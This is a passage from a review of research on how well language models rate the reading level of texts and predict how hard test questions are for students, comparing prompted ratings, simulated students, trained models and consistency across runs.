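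With its best prompt, Gemma 3 scored 77.4 on Italian and 26.6 on English. This doesn't show that it is better at Italian, because almost all the Italian texts are at A2 or B1, which left in effect only two levels to choose from. The test also mixes reading material with learners' own writing, which was often easier to classify. In English, XLM-R scored 83 on learners' writing and 58 on reading texts, and in Spanish it scored 98 and 43. The overall figures may therefore make these models look better at rating reading material than they are.

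Adding the official definitions for reading to the prompt made Gemma 3 worse, cutting its average from 38.8 to 23.3. This seems to contradict Grossman and Chen, who found that definitions helped. Both studies include Hindi sentences from the same source. On those sentences, the definitions raised the correlation by 0.20 in Grossman and Chen's study but lowered F1 by about 14 points in the Gemma 3 study. The models and prompts differed, but both results could hold even for a single model. If the definitions led it to rank the texts more accurately but label most of them one level too low, the correlation would rise and the share of correct levels would fall.

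Longer texts are easier to rate. Matsumura and Arase (2026), in *A Benchmark Study of Multi-Granular CEFR Level Assessment*, trained 13 models on the English reading texts from the same collection. The models' F1 scores (here on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level counting equally) ranged from 0.49 to 0.59 on single sentences and from 0.75 to 0.90 on whole documents. RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, had the best document score, ahead of much larger models. With only 93 test documents, the ranking could easily change, but the larger models clearly had no large advantage. Matsumura and Arase conclude that even the document ratings need to improve before classroom use.

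Benedetto, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing how accurately large language models encode and apply the Common European Framework*, found that models hold some information about the CEFR levels but make little use of it in practical tasks, with results that would often be unusable in education. So a teacher who asks a program to explain B1 can't tell from a good answer whether it can recognise a B1 text.

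The human labels in all of these tests are open to question. Nearly half of the collections that Imperial and colleagues gathered lack details of who assigned the levels and how well those people agreed.

### Subjects and genres

A model's average error across school subjects can hide large differences between them. Paraschiv, Dascalu and Solnyshkina (2025), in *Assessing the Readability of Russian Textbooks Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the ten most representative passages from each of 154 Russian textbooks for grades 2 to 11 and asked what age each passage would suit. For most subjects, its answers were off by about one year on average, but the error was 1.3 years for physics, 1.7 for informatics and nearly 2 for music.

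GPT-4o overestimated the difficulty of texts for younger students and underestimated it for older students, another case of range compression. It also tended to overestimate the difficulty of texts on art, music, informatics and physics. Paraschiv and colleagues suggest that specialised terms may be part of the reason, as some fifth-grade textbooks contain more of them than books for higher grades. A music book for young children has to introduce words like "tempo", and a model may treat these as signs of an older reader even though the lesson is meant to teach them.

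The largest errors on literature were underestimates. GPT-4o reasonably judged one passage, a lullaby, suitable for small children, but the textbook used it for literary analysis with much older students. Another passage was a famous nonsense text by Ludmila Petrushevskaya, made almost entirely of invented words in correct Russian grammar, which the textbook used to teach linguistic principles. The model was given the passages without the exercises that made them hard. A program that rates each passage in a library separately will make the same mistake, whichever model it uses.

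The probabilities behind GPT-4o's answers were little help in detecting these errors. For music they stayed high although the answers were nearly two years off. They were noticeably lower for wrong answers in only a few subjects, most clearly physics. Paraschiv and colleagues also asked the model to play a student in the relevant class and say whether it understood the passage. It mostly answered yes, even in art and music, where its age estimates had been too high, so two reasonable prompts gave different impressions of the same passage's difficulty.

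Differences between school subjects also appear when the reference rating comes from a formula. *Evaluation of GPT-generated Readability Scores*, a paper presented at the American Educational Research Association's 2026 meeting, compared grade levels from GPT with traditional readability measures. The correlations were moderate to strong, highest for science texts, lower for social studies and lowest for language arts. Giving the model examples made little difference.

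Readability formulas are weak on stories and poems, as Nelson and colleagues found when they compared Lexile with experts' grade bands for narratives. If GPT departs from the formulas more often on literature, it may be making mistakes, or it may be responding to themes and figurative language that the formulas miss. Comparing GPT with the formulas can't show which explanation is right, so it can't establish that GPT is least reliable on stories and poems.

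### Ten texts and 63 teachers

A small study for the British Council shows more clearly where the different kinds of rating disagree. Ünaldi and Ateş (2025), in *Evaluating text suitability for English for Academic Purposes reading assessment*, chose ten texts, most with some unusual property, and asked 63 university English teachers in Turkey and the UK to judge them for an entrance-level reading test. They also ran the texts through Lexile, Coh-Metrix and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5. Before the rating, they had ChatGPT-5 process the CEFR descriptions, 30 passages from the IELTS English test and 30 extracts from first-year university textbooks. Both the teachers and ChatGPT-5 scored overall difficulty from 1 to 5.

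| Text | Notable property | Teachers | ChatGPT-5 | Lexile range | Teachers calling it suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary story | Figurative style | 3.6 | 2 | 800–900 | 11% |
| Globalisation | Ordinary | 2.7 | 4 | 1200–1300 | 84% |
| Pastoralism | Rare words | 2.9 | 3 | 1100–1200 | 60% |
| Morality | Abstract | 4.1 | 5 | 1100–1200 | 37% |
| Internet | Ordinary | 1.7 | 3 | 1100–1200 | 83% |
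| Coal | Complex grammar | 2.3 | 3 | 1400–1500 | 87% |
| Reading | Specialist topic | 2.9 | 4 | 1100–1200 | 56% |
| Food production | Deliberately incoherent | 3.5 | 3 | 1200–1300 | 23% |
| Football | Cultural references | 3.2 | 3 | 1300–1400 | 17% |
| Meteorite impact | Ordinary | 2.8 | 4 | 1200–1300 | 76% |

Lexile gives the same range to the text on morality, which the teachers found hardest, and the text on the internet, which they found easiest. The morality text uses common words in abstract senses, such as "reason" to mean good judgement, which a count of word frequency can't detect. ChatGPT-5 identified the abstractness and gave the text its highest score. Like the teachers, it also rated the coal text as manageable despite its long sentences, while Lexile rated that text the hardest of the ten.

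ChatGPT-5 did less well on style, subject knowledge and coherence. It rated the literary story as easy because the sentences were simple, but the teachers thought its descriptive and metaphorical language would cause trouble. It rated the football article as suitable for the test, though most teachers objected that readers would need to know the sport and its jargon. Its clearest failure was with the text on food production, in which Ünaldi and Ateş had broken the references and shifted the topic mid-paragraph. The teachers complained that sentences did not follow from each other, but ChatGPT-5 described the sequence as clear and logical.

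Ünaldi and Ateş describe ChatGPT-5 as generally in line with the teachers, especially on ordinary texts, but the overall difficulty scores don't support this very well. Across the ten texts, the rank correlation with the teachers' scores is only about 0.03 for ChatGPT-5 and about −0.36 for Lexile. These figures shouldn't be applied to a normal library, because the researchers picked most of the texts to expose disagreements and a single text can change the result considerably. Without the literary story, ChatGPT-5's correlation rises to about 0.30. On the three ordinary texts, ChatGPT-5 agreed with the teachers that the internet text was easiest, but it rated each text more than a point harder than they did.

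Its CEFR labels were even less informative. It labelled five texts B2, including the ones the teachers considered easiest and hardest, although its own difficulty scores for the five ranged from 2 to 5. A program that chose reading material by label alone would treat them as interchangeable.

ChatGPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model in any of these tests of existing texts, and OpenAI has since replaced it. There seem to be no comparable results for 2026 models. A newer model may well detect that a paragraph changes topic halfway through. Other errors depend less on ability because the model lacks the relevant information, such as the exercise that goes with a lullaby or how a publisher assigns its grades.

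### Agreement as evidence about students

None of the language-model tests in this section measured how well schoolchildren understood the texts. They compared the models' ratings with reference ratings from teachers, textbook grades, publishers, CEFR annotators, formulas and adult readers. Agreement with a reference rating is evidence about students only to the extent that the rating predicts their performance, and even then it is weaker evidence than it appears.

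Suppose a model's ratings correlate with Lexile at 0.75, and Lexile correlates with students' comprehension at 0.70, about what independent tests have found. It seems to follow that the model predicts comprehension fairly well. But if a and b are the two known correlations on the same texts, the third can lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The correlation between the model's ratings and comprehension could be anywhere from about 0.05 to almost 1. The extremes are unlikely, but the two correlations can't rule them out, because the model might share exactly the part of Lexile that predicts comprehension, or mostly the part that doesn't. If the model matched a formula very closely, a school would also have little reason to use it instead of the formula.

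Expert judgement is better evidence on some points. The teachers in the British Council study noticed incoherence and unfamiliar subject matter, both of which probably make a text harder for many students. But experts also consider things that may not affect comprehension, such as a novel's themes. A model that learns to do the same will match the experts' ratings, but its ratings will be of little use to a school trying to judge which students could read the book. The teachers also disagreed considerably with each other. Their scores for a single text typically had a standard deviation of about one point on the five-point scale, which the average score doesn't show.

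For some decisions, a model only has to agree with experts. If a school wants to know where its own teachers would place a new book, their judgement is the right reference rating. Predicting whether a particular fifth-grader will understand the book requires results from students who have read texts that the model rated, and those students should be similar in age and background to the ones who will get the book. The eye-tracking study of *Guardian* articles came closest to this because it measured readers directly, but it tested only adults. The language models' poor results in that study show that a model can agree reasonably well with human judges in one test and still predict little about readers in another.

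## Language models predicting how hard a question is for students

Test makers record who answers each question correctly, so researchers can check a language model's difficulty ratings against student performance instead of relying on the judgement of teachers or publishers. The simplest method, asking the model how hard a question is, works only moderately well. Most models do better than chance at picking the harder of two questions, but they rate many hard questions as easy, and some newer models make this mistake more often than older ones.

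Suppose a practice app generates a question about what would happen to a pond if all its frogs died. No student has answered it yet, so its difficulty can't be estimated from student answers. Researchers have tried four other methods, sometimes in combination.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Needs earlier student data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a rating | The question, usually with the correct answer | A number, a label such as "hard", or a choice of the harder of two questions | No |
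| Simulated students | The question without the answer, often with a description of a student | Answers, whose share correct serves as the rating | No |
| Reasoning features | The text a model writes while working out the answer | Measurements such as length, which a second program turns into a rating | Yes, to train the second program |
| Training on field-tested items | Many questions with known difficulties | A program that rates new questions | Yes |

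### Asking for a rating

Li and colleagues ran the largest comparison, which they released in December 2025 and published at a conference in July 2026. They tested 20 models, one of them both with and without its reasoning mode, on 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), 793 from Cambridge English reading tests, and 1,338 reading and writing and 1,385 maths questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. The table gives the rank correlations between some of the models' ratings and how difficult the questions were for real students.

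| Model | USMLE | Cambridge | SAT reading and writing | SAT maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| *Average of all 21* | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

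The overall average correlation of 0.28 includes some small, old models that could barely do the task, so GPT-4.1's 0.44 is a better indication of what a product could have achieved at the time. Even 0.44 is modest. If both sets of ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation would put about 65 out of 100 pairs of questions in the right order, compared with 50 by guessing.

Models that were better at answering the questions were not necessarily better at rating their difficulty. GPT-5 answered about 95% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 about 90%, but GPT-5's ratings were worse on three of the four exams. Models' ratings also did not predict their own mistakes well. Li and colleagues compared questions a model had failed with questions it had answered correctly, and found that on average the model had rated the failed question as harder only about 56% of the time.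 GPT-5 did best, at 67%.

### Hard questions rated as easy

Li and colleagues found that the models' difficulty ratings were bunched into much too narrow a range. The advanced models also underestimated overall how hard the questions were for students.

Wang and colleagues show how this affects the labels a teacher would see. In a July 2026 paper, they asked nine GPT models to label 217 college-admission reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. The table shows how GPT-4.1 and the much newer GPT-5.4 labelled the questions in each group.

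| Difficulty for students | GPT-4.1: easy | GPT-4.1: medium | GPT-4.1: hard | GPT-5.4: easy | GPT-5.4: medium | GPT-5.4: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55% | 44% | 1% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Medium | 7% | 85% | 8% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Hard | 5% | 52% | 43% | 57% | 38% | 5% |

GPT-5.4 labelled more than half of the hard questions easy and only one in twenty of them hard. GPT-5 labelled no questions hard. The figures for GPT-4.1 come from its best setting, with randomness turned off, but even at its default setting it labelled 54% of all questions correctly, compared with 37% for GPT-5.4.

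The newer models were much better at ranking the questions by difficulty than at assigning them difficulty levels. At default settings, the rank correlation was 0.50 for GPT-4.1, 0.48 for GPT-5.2, 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.40 for GPT-5.4. A school with some field-tested questions could in principle correct a model that rates everything too low. But it couldn't do much with GPT-5.4's labels, because the model called almost all of both the easy and the medium questions "easy", and relabelling can't separate them afterwards.

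GPT-5 rated question difficulty less accurately when it reasoned more. It labelled 50% of the questions correctly at its lowest reasoning setting, but only about 39% at the default and highest settings. Example questions with known difficulty helped GPT-5 slightly, whereas GPT-4.1 did best without any.

### What models can solve and students can't

One plausible explanation is what psychologists call the curse of knowledge, in which people who know something well find it hard to judge how difficult it is for others. Li and colleagues looked for a version of this in the 21 language models by treating them as a class of students and fitting the Rasch model to their answers to measure which questions were hard for them.

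The clearest result came from the medical exam, where a question's difficulty for students made almost no difference to whether the models could solve it. Of all the medical questions, 75.6% were each solved by over 90% of the models, compared with 70.4% of the hardest third for students. On the other exams, the models found the students' hardest questions somewhat harder. For SAT maths, for example, the figures were 54.6% of all questions and 32.2% of the hardest third.

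Li and colleagues calculated question difficulty from the combined answers of 21 models. The results had rank correlations with student difficulty of 0.13 for the medical exam and 0.39 for SAT maths, which is only about as good as one average model's direct ratings.

The models' ratings also agreed more with each other than with the students' results, and the more advanced models agreed with each other especially closely. If two products both rate the frog question as easy, they may be making the same mistake, so the second rating adds less support than it seems to. Averaging several models' ratings has the same weakness. On SAT maths, averaging 14 models raised the best correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, but adding more, weaker models then lowered it. On the medical exam, adding weaker models to the best one lowered the correlation from the start.

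### Fractions and the "Easy Trap"

*The "Easy Trap"* (La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, shows a kind of difficulty that models can miss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.2 and Microsoft Copilot rated the difficulty of 32 arithmetic questions, based on material from grades 3 to 7, on a scale of 1 to 100. Each system rated every question five times, giving 640 ratings in total. The study compared these ratings with the answers of 770 second-year undergraduates at an Indonesian university, who were not allowed calculators.

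The rank correlations were 0.70 for Claude, 0.62 for Gemini, 0.57 for ChatGPT and 0.52 for Copilot. With only 32 questions, the differences between the four could easily be chance. All of them are higher than most of the correlations that Li and colleagues found, but the worst errors had a clear pattern. The five questions that the systems underestimated most among the 11 on fractions were these:

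| Question | Students correct | Average rating (1–100) | Common wrong answers | Likely reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ÷ 1/2 | 34% | 12.3 | 50, 100 | Division should make a number smaller |
| Estimate 12/13 + 7/8 | 38% | 13.1 | 19, 21 | Adding only the top or only the bottom numbers |
| 2 3/5 + 1 2/3 | 43% | 17.1 | 3 5/8, 3 8/15 | Adding top and bottom numbers separately |
| 2/3 − 3/5 | 45% | 14.5 | 1/2, 1/5 | Treating top and bottom as unrelated whole numbers |
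| 12/15 ÷ 4/15 | 55% | 13.3 | 3/15, 1/5 | Dividing 12 by 4 but keeping the 15 |

Every question had four answer options, so guessing would give 25% correct. The students did little better than that on 100 ÷ 1/2, which all four systems placed near the bottom of the difficulty scale. Someone who knows the rule can solve it in one step, but a student who believes division makes numbers smaller will confidently choose 50.

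La Hadi and colleagues think the models rate how hard a question ought to be, given when schools teach the topic, and not how hard it is for students who never properly understood it. The ratings fit this explanation, but the study didn't test it directly. The prompt didn't mention common errors, and adding some might have helped. The evidence also comes from a few fraction questions at one university, so it doesn't establish that models make the same mistake in algebra or science.

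### Asking models to act as students

A model could answer a question as a student would instead of rating its difficulty. Li and colleagues tried this by prompting models to act as weak, average or strong students, but the prompts usually changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. When told to be a weak student, GPT-5 fell from 92.4% to 91.4% correct on SAT maths, and GPT-4.1 rose from 88.8% to 91.5% on reading and writing. An app that used these answers to represent struggling students would rate nearly all the questions as within their ability.

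The same prompts had more effect on ratings. When Li and colleagues averaged each model's ratings from the weak, average, strong and ordinary prompts, GPT-5's mean correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47, GPT-4.1's from 0.44 to 0.51, and the average across all models from 0.28 to 0.35. They think averaging helped because it cancelled out random variation, not because the models had successfully imitated students.

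Random variation may not fully explain GPT-5's results. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the weak-student prompt raised the share of reading and writing questions that GPT-5 labelled correctly from 38% to 49%, while the share with the good-student prompt was 37%. If the prompts only added noise, they should have had similar effects. The weak-student prompt seems to have offset some of GPT-5's tendency to rate questions as easier than they are. For most other models, however, such prompts had small or inconsistent effects on overall accuracy.

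### Simulated classrooms

*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much more success with simulated students. The study tested ten open models using 631 multiple-choice maths questions from NAEP, the US national assessment. NAEP publishes the percentage of students in grade 4, 8 or 12 who answered each question correctly.

A model answered each question 300 times, each time as a different simulated student. The prompt gave the student's grade and one of NAEP's four achievement levels, with a description of what students at that level can do. Each simulated class of 300 had 75 students at the "below basic" level, 105 at "basic", 75 at "proficient" and 45 at "advanced". The researchers used the share of correct answers as the prediction for each question. They also fitted a Rasch model to the answers to estimate each question's difficulty.

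The table gives ordinary correlations between the simulated and real percentages of correct answers, along with the model's accuracy when it wasn't playing a student.

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
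| Three best Gemma models, averaged | | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| All ten models, averaged | | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The last row is probably the better guide to what a test maker could expect, because Acquaye and colleagues picked the three Gemma models after seeing how well they did. Its result is still far better than those from asking the same models directly what percentage of students would answer correctly, which gave correlations between about −0.14 and 0.14. Asking GPT-4o directly gave a correlation of at most 0.15.

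Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models with weaker maths skills make better simulated students, since a model that rarely fails can't show where students fail. The three models in their best combination had accuracies of 72%, 74% and 83%, while Llama 3.3 70B, with 92%, predicted difficulty relatively poorly. But low accuracy can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B was slightly less accurate than Gemma 3 27B (81% against 83%), yet its correlations were below 0.45 while Gemma's were above 0.70 in every grade. The Gemma models may be better at playing students for reasons unrelated to maths.

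Giving the students varied first names also helped. With a class of 50, it raised Gemma 2 9B's correlations from 0.62, 0.57 and 0.67 to 0.72, 0.66 and 0.74, a bigger improvement than increasing the class from 50 to 300 without names. Acquaye and colleagues don't know why. The names might make the prompts more specific, or they might activate stereotypes about race and gender, which would be an uncomfortable basis for a difficulty rating.

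The simulated students got questions wrong about as often as real students did, but they often chose different wrong answers. Their most popular wrong answer matched that of real students for only 31–47% of questions, depending on the model. The paper compares this with a chance level of 25% for questions with four options, but only three of those options are wrong, so picking a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time. The worst models therefore did no better than chance. A simulation might correctly predict that many students will get 100 ÷ 1/2 wrong without predicting that they will answer 50.

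The method did much worse on 150 maths questions from Eedi, a UK learning platform, where the rank correlation was only 0.27. A method that had learned from real students' results did slightly worse, at 0.25, so their difficulty may have been hard for any method to predict. Still, a test maker can't count on correlations of 0.7 outside NAEP.

### Why both results can hold

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a language model can act as a student because they measured different things. Li and colleagues measured how much a model's overall accuracy fell, while Acquaye and colleagues measured whether it failed more often on the questions that real students find harder. Suppose a simulated class answers one question correctly in 285 of 300 attempts (95%) and another in 240 (80%), while 70% and 45% of real students get them right. The simulated students do far too well, but they rank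 the two questions in the correct order. With only one attempt at each question, as in the study by Li and colleagues, the model would probably have answered both correctly, and the difference in difficulty would not have shown.

The studies also used different models and prompts. Even over many attempts, GPT-5 makes too few mistakes for them to separate most questions by difficulty, whereas Gemma 2 9B gets more than a quarter of the NAEP questions wrong on its own. Li and colleagues deliberately left the models to work out what a weak student is like, while Acquaye and colleagues described each level in detail.

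The results of direct ratings are harder to reconcile. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and difficulty for students was 0.55 on SAT maths but close to zero on NAEP maths. Acquaye and colleagues asked for a percentage and compared questions only within a grade, which may explain part of the gap. Neither study tested the other's prompt, so a developer choosing one for new questions would have to try both on questions that students have already answered.

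### Training on field-tested items

A developer with a stock of such questions can also train a program on them. The developer gives it the questions, adjusts it until its ratings fit the measured difficulties, and then tests it on questions it hasn't seen.

Small language models often predict question difficulty as well as large ones, or better. Wang and colleagues trained ConvBERT, a model that reads text but doesn't generate it, on about 1,000 of their reading and writing questions. Its best version labelled the difficulty of 137 of the 217 test questions correctly. GPT-4.1, the best of the models that were prompted without training, got 134 right, while GPT-5.4 got only 81. *Item Difficulty Modeling Using Fine-Tuned Small and Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that GPT-4 did poorly on medical questions and that a combination of small trained models did better.

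More training questions don't necessarily make predictions more accurate. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) describes a 2019 study with 12,038 medical licensing questions in which the correlation between predicted and actual difficulty reached only 0.32. One reason may be that the exam's writers follow strict rules against long-winded wording, misleading details and hints about the answer. These rules make the questions fairer but remove the visible features that a program could use to tell hard questions from easy ones.

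Some researchers therefore train programs on students' individual answers and not just on each question's overall difficulty. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (Ormerod, 2026) trains a model to reproduce the errors of students at different levels of ability, and calculates the difficulty from the resulting probabilities. In *Reasoning and Sampling-Augmented MCQ Difficulty Prediction via LLMs* (Feng, Tran and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes out the steps to the correct answer and, for each wrong option, the mistake that might lead a student to choose it. The method then learns from data on which options students chose. This could in principle capture misconceptions like the ones about fractions, but this was the trained method in the test on Eedi questions, where its correlation was only 0.25.

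### Using the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their work before answering, and this text can show that a question required effort even if the answer is correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Episodes in LLM Reasoning Traces Enable Interpretable Human Item Difficulty Prediction*, developed Epi2Diff, a method that uses this text to predict question difficulty. Two open models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, solve each question under an ordinary prompt and under three others that describe a weak, a medium and a strong student. A small classifier then labels every sentence of the reasoning as one of eight activities, such as reading, planning, carrying out a step or checking. Its labels matched human labels about 80% of the time.

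Epi2Diff turns the labelled text into 83 numbers that measure how long the reasoning and the answer are, how much of the text goes to each activity, and how often one activity follows another. Another program learns from field-tested questions to predict difficulty, using these numbers and a numerical summary of the question's meaning. The table compares Epi2Diff with the best models that rated the questions without training and the best that were trained on the question text.

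| Exam and measure | Best prompted model | Best model trained on text | Epi2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT maths, correct labels | 44.9% | 69.8% | 73.0% |
| SAT reading and writing, correct labels | 47.8% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| Cambridge, variation in difficulty explained | below 0 | 29.9% | 39.6% |
| USMLE, variation in difficulty explained | below 0 | 7.6% | 12.1% |

A figure below zero means the ratings were further from the true difficulties than if the model had given every question the average difficulty. The prompted models may still have put the questions in a useful order, since this measure also penalises ratings that are too low overall or have the wrong spread. Training corrects most of those errors, which is why even small trained models do so much better on this measure.

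A model's reasoning improves difficulty predictions most on questions that students have to solve in several steps. On SAT maths, using the question's meaning alone gave 60.9% correct labels, and adding features of the reasoning raised this to 73.0%. Harder questions produced longer reasoning, with more time spent carrying out steps and more switching between analysis and calculation. Reasoning length alone gave only about 55% correct labels. On SAT reading and writing, Epi2Diff was less than one percentage point ahead of the best text-only models, and on the medical exam it explained just over a tenth of the variation in difficulty.

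The length of a model's reasoning also has a limited resemblance to human effort. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that models write more on visual puzzles that take people longer. But on a given puzzle, people spent longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while models wrote more when they failed. People seem to give up where models keep going. Long reasoning from a model can therefore be a useful sign that a question is hard, but it doesn't show what a student would do with the question.

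### Tests of newer models

The most recent test, by Xiong and colleagues in October 2026, suggests that newer models are better at ranking questions by difficulty. Claude Opus 5's direct ratings had a rank correlation with actual difficulty of 0.44 on 201 USMLE questions and 0.49 on 158 questions from PANCE, the US licensing exam for physician assistants. GPT-5 had reached 0.36 on the full set of USMLE questions, and the average model in the study by Li and colleagues only 0.13. The USMLE questions have been public since 2024, so some models may have seen them in training. The PANCE difficulties are not public, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results.

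The improvement is clearest in Google's Gemma models, which are small enough for a test maker to run on its own computers. On the questions that Xiong and colleagues used for training, direct ratings by Gemma 3 27B had correlations of 0.08 for USMLE and 0.15 for PANCE. Ratings by Gemma 4 31B, which is only slightly larger, had correlations of 0.35 and 0.41. So a more capable model is not necessarily a worse judge of difficulty.

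Xiong and colleagues raised the correlations further, to 0.42 and 0.44, by having Gemma 4 pick the harder of two questions. They paired each question with about 40 others, asked about every pair in both orders, and used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into scores. Ten to fifteen comparisons per question gave most of the benefit. Comparisons probably help because they don't require an estimate of the students' ability. But as with the teachers' choices in the CLEAR corpus, a question's level can't be determined from the scores alone.

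Capable models still made poor simulated examinees. Xiong and colleagues had 13 models answer the questions and recorded the probability each gave to the correct option, which can distinguish a confident correct answer from a lucky one. The best correlations came from two older models of middling ability, Mistral Small 3.1 for USMLE (0.33) and Llama 3.1 70B for PANCE (0.39). OpenAI's much stronger gpt-oss-120b reached only 0.02 and 0.06. Even the best simulated examinees did worse than Gemma 4's comparisons, so the large advantage that Acquaye and colleagues found for simulation doesn't seem to extend to medical exams. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also warns against assuming that a model's uncertainty reflects how difficult people find a question.

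It is less clear whether newer models have stopped rating hard questions as easy. For Claude Opus 5, Xiong and colleagues report only correlations, which would be just as high if all its ratings were far too low. GPT-5.4 is the newest model with published results on whether its ratings are at the right level, and it did badly. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models, but there seem to be no comparable tests of them.

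Xiong and colleagues combined comparisons, ratings, simulated answers and simple features such as question length, and got correlations of 0.44 for USMLE and 0.49 for PANCE, about the same as Claude Opus 5 alone. The errors were still large. On USMLE, the typical error was 0.278 on a scale from 0 to 1.3, about a tenth less than the 0.311 from giving every question the average difficulty. On PANCE, it was about one unit on the Rasch scale. With an error of that size, a student predicted to have a 50% chance of answering correctly would really have a 27% or 73% chance. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such ratings can't replace field testing, but suggest using them to flag questions that look unusually easy or hard, or to supplement student data when only a few students have answered a question.

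## Why the same material gets different ratings

A chatbot may rate the ecosystem passage as grade 5 on Monday and grade 6 on Tuesday, although nobody has changed a word of it. To see how much this matters, it helps to split a rating into three parts:

rating = true level + shared bias + run-to-run noise

Bias is the part of a model's rating error that stays the same across runs, and noise is the part that varies. Suppose a passage belongs in grade 5, the model's bias is one grade too high, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 grade. Averaging ten independent runs divides that standard deviation by the square root of ten, to about 0.25 grade, but leaves the bias at one grade. The typical error (the root mean square) therefore only falls from about 1.28 grades to 1.03.

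Averaging several runs can make the correct rating less likely. If the noise follows a bell curve and the program rounds to the nearest grade, a single run gives the correct grade 5 about 24% of the time, by luck. The average of ten runs rounds to grade 5 about 2% of the time and almost always rounds to grade 6. A teacher who saw ten ratings clustered around 6 could reasonably conclude that the rating was stable, but not that it was correct.

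### Random sampling

Noise arises because a language model usually draws its reply at random, according to each reply's probability. In the earlier invented example, the pond passage had a 0.40 probability of a 3, 0.55 of a 4 and 0.05 of a 5, so two runs would give the same rating only about 47% of the time. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0, the model always gives the most probable reply, which here is a 4.

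Few studies have repeated reading-level ratings. The closest figure is from *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to rating words' properties with models, which reports that two runs usually correlate above 0.96. Most other figures come from marking students' work, where a model also has to turn a text into a number. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 165 psychology assignments five times each at temperature 0. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models score 996 short science answers three times. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports five runs of smaller models trained to mark handwritten exams.

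The table gives the single-run intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 if each piece of work gets the same score on every run.

| Work and model | ICC | How often the result repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.968–0.999 | Same degree class for 87–99% of assignments |
| Short answers: DeepSeek | 0.977 | Same score 72% of the time |
| Short answers: Qianwen | 0.945 | Same score 41% of the time |
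| Short answers: GPT | 0.935 | Same score 36% of the time |
| Handwritten exams: InternVL3 | 0.874 | Same score 50% of the time |
| Handwritten exams: Qwen2.5-VL | 0.790 | Same score 42% of the time |

Scores can have a high ICC and still change more often than not, because the ICC compares the noise with the spread of the material. If the texts in a library have a standard deviation of three grades, noise of 0.8 grade gives an ICC of about 0.93. If their standard deviation is only 0.8 grade, the same noise gives an ICC of 0.5. A vendor could therefore report excellent reliability across grades 1 to 12 for a program that can't consistently tell grade 4 from grade 5.

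### Prompt wording and the scale

Changing the prompt changes the probabilities of a model's possible replies, even when a person would think both prompts mean the same thing. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts on 153 of their assignments. The prompts differed in how much of the marking criteria they included, whether they gave the usual spread of marks, and whether the model had to mark directly, criterion by criterion, or by choosing a degree class first. Depending on the prompt, the typical error on the UK's 100-point scale ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 10.5 to 11.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 8.8 to 9.5 for GPT-5.4.

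Including the full marking criteria in the prompt increased Gemini's average error by about 1.3 points and made almost no difference to the other two models. The best prompt was different for each model, and a prompt that worked well at one university often worked badly at another, though the samples were small and chance could explain some of this.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports that which of three common prompting strategies was used mattered little compared with other sources of variation, which is compatible with the narrow range for GPT-5.4. Sensitivity to wording seems to depend on the model, so developers have to measure it for the model they use.

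The scale in the prompt also matters. Giving models the CEFR definitions helped in some of the earlier tests and hurt in others. In the tests by Belem and colleagues, the strength of the correlations with human judgements differed by only 0.05 to 0.10 between the three prompts, but ratings on the 0-to-100 scale ran in the opposite direction from those produced with the other two. A program that treated a high score as "hard" when it meant "easy" would give the hardest texts to the weakest readers.

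### Earlier messages and text length

A model's reply depends on everything in the conversation so far. If a teacher pastes in ten passages one at a time, the model's input for the tenth also includes the first nine and its ratings of them. After a run of easy texts, the model may rate an ordinary one as hard.

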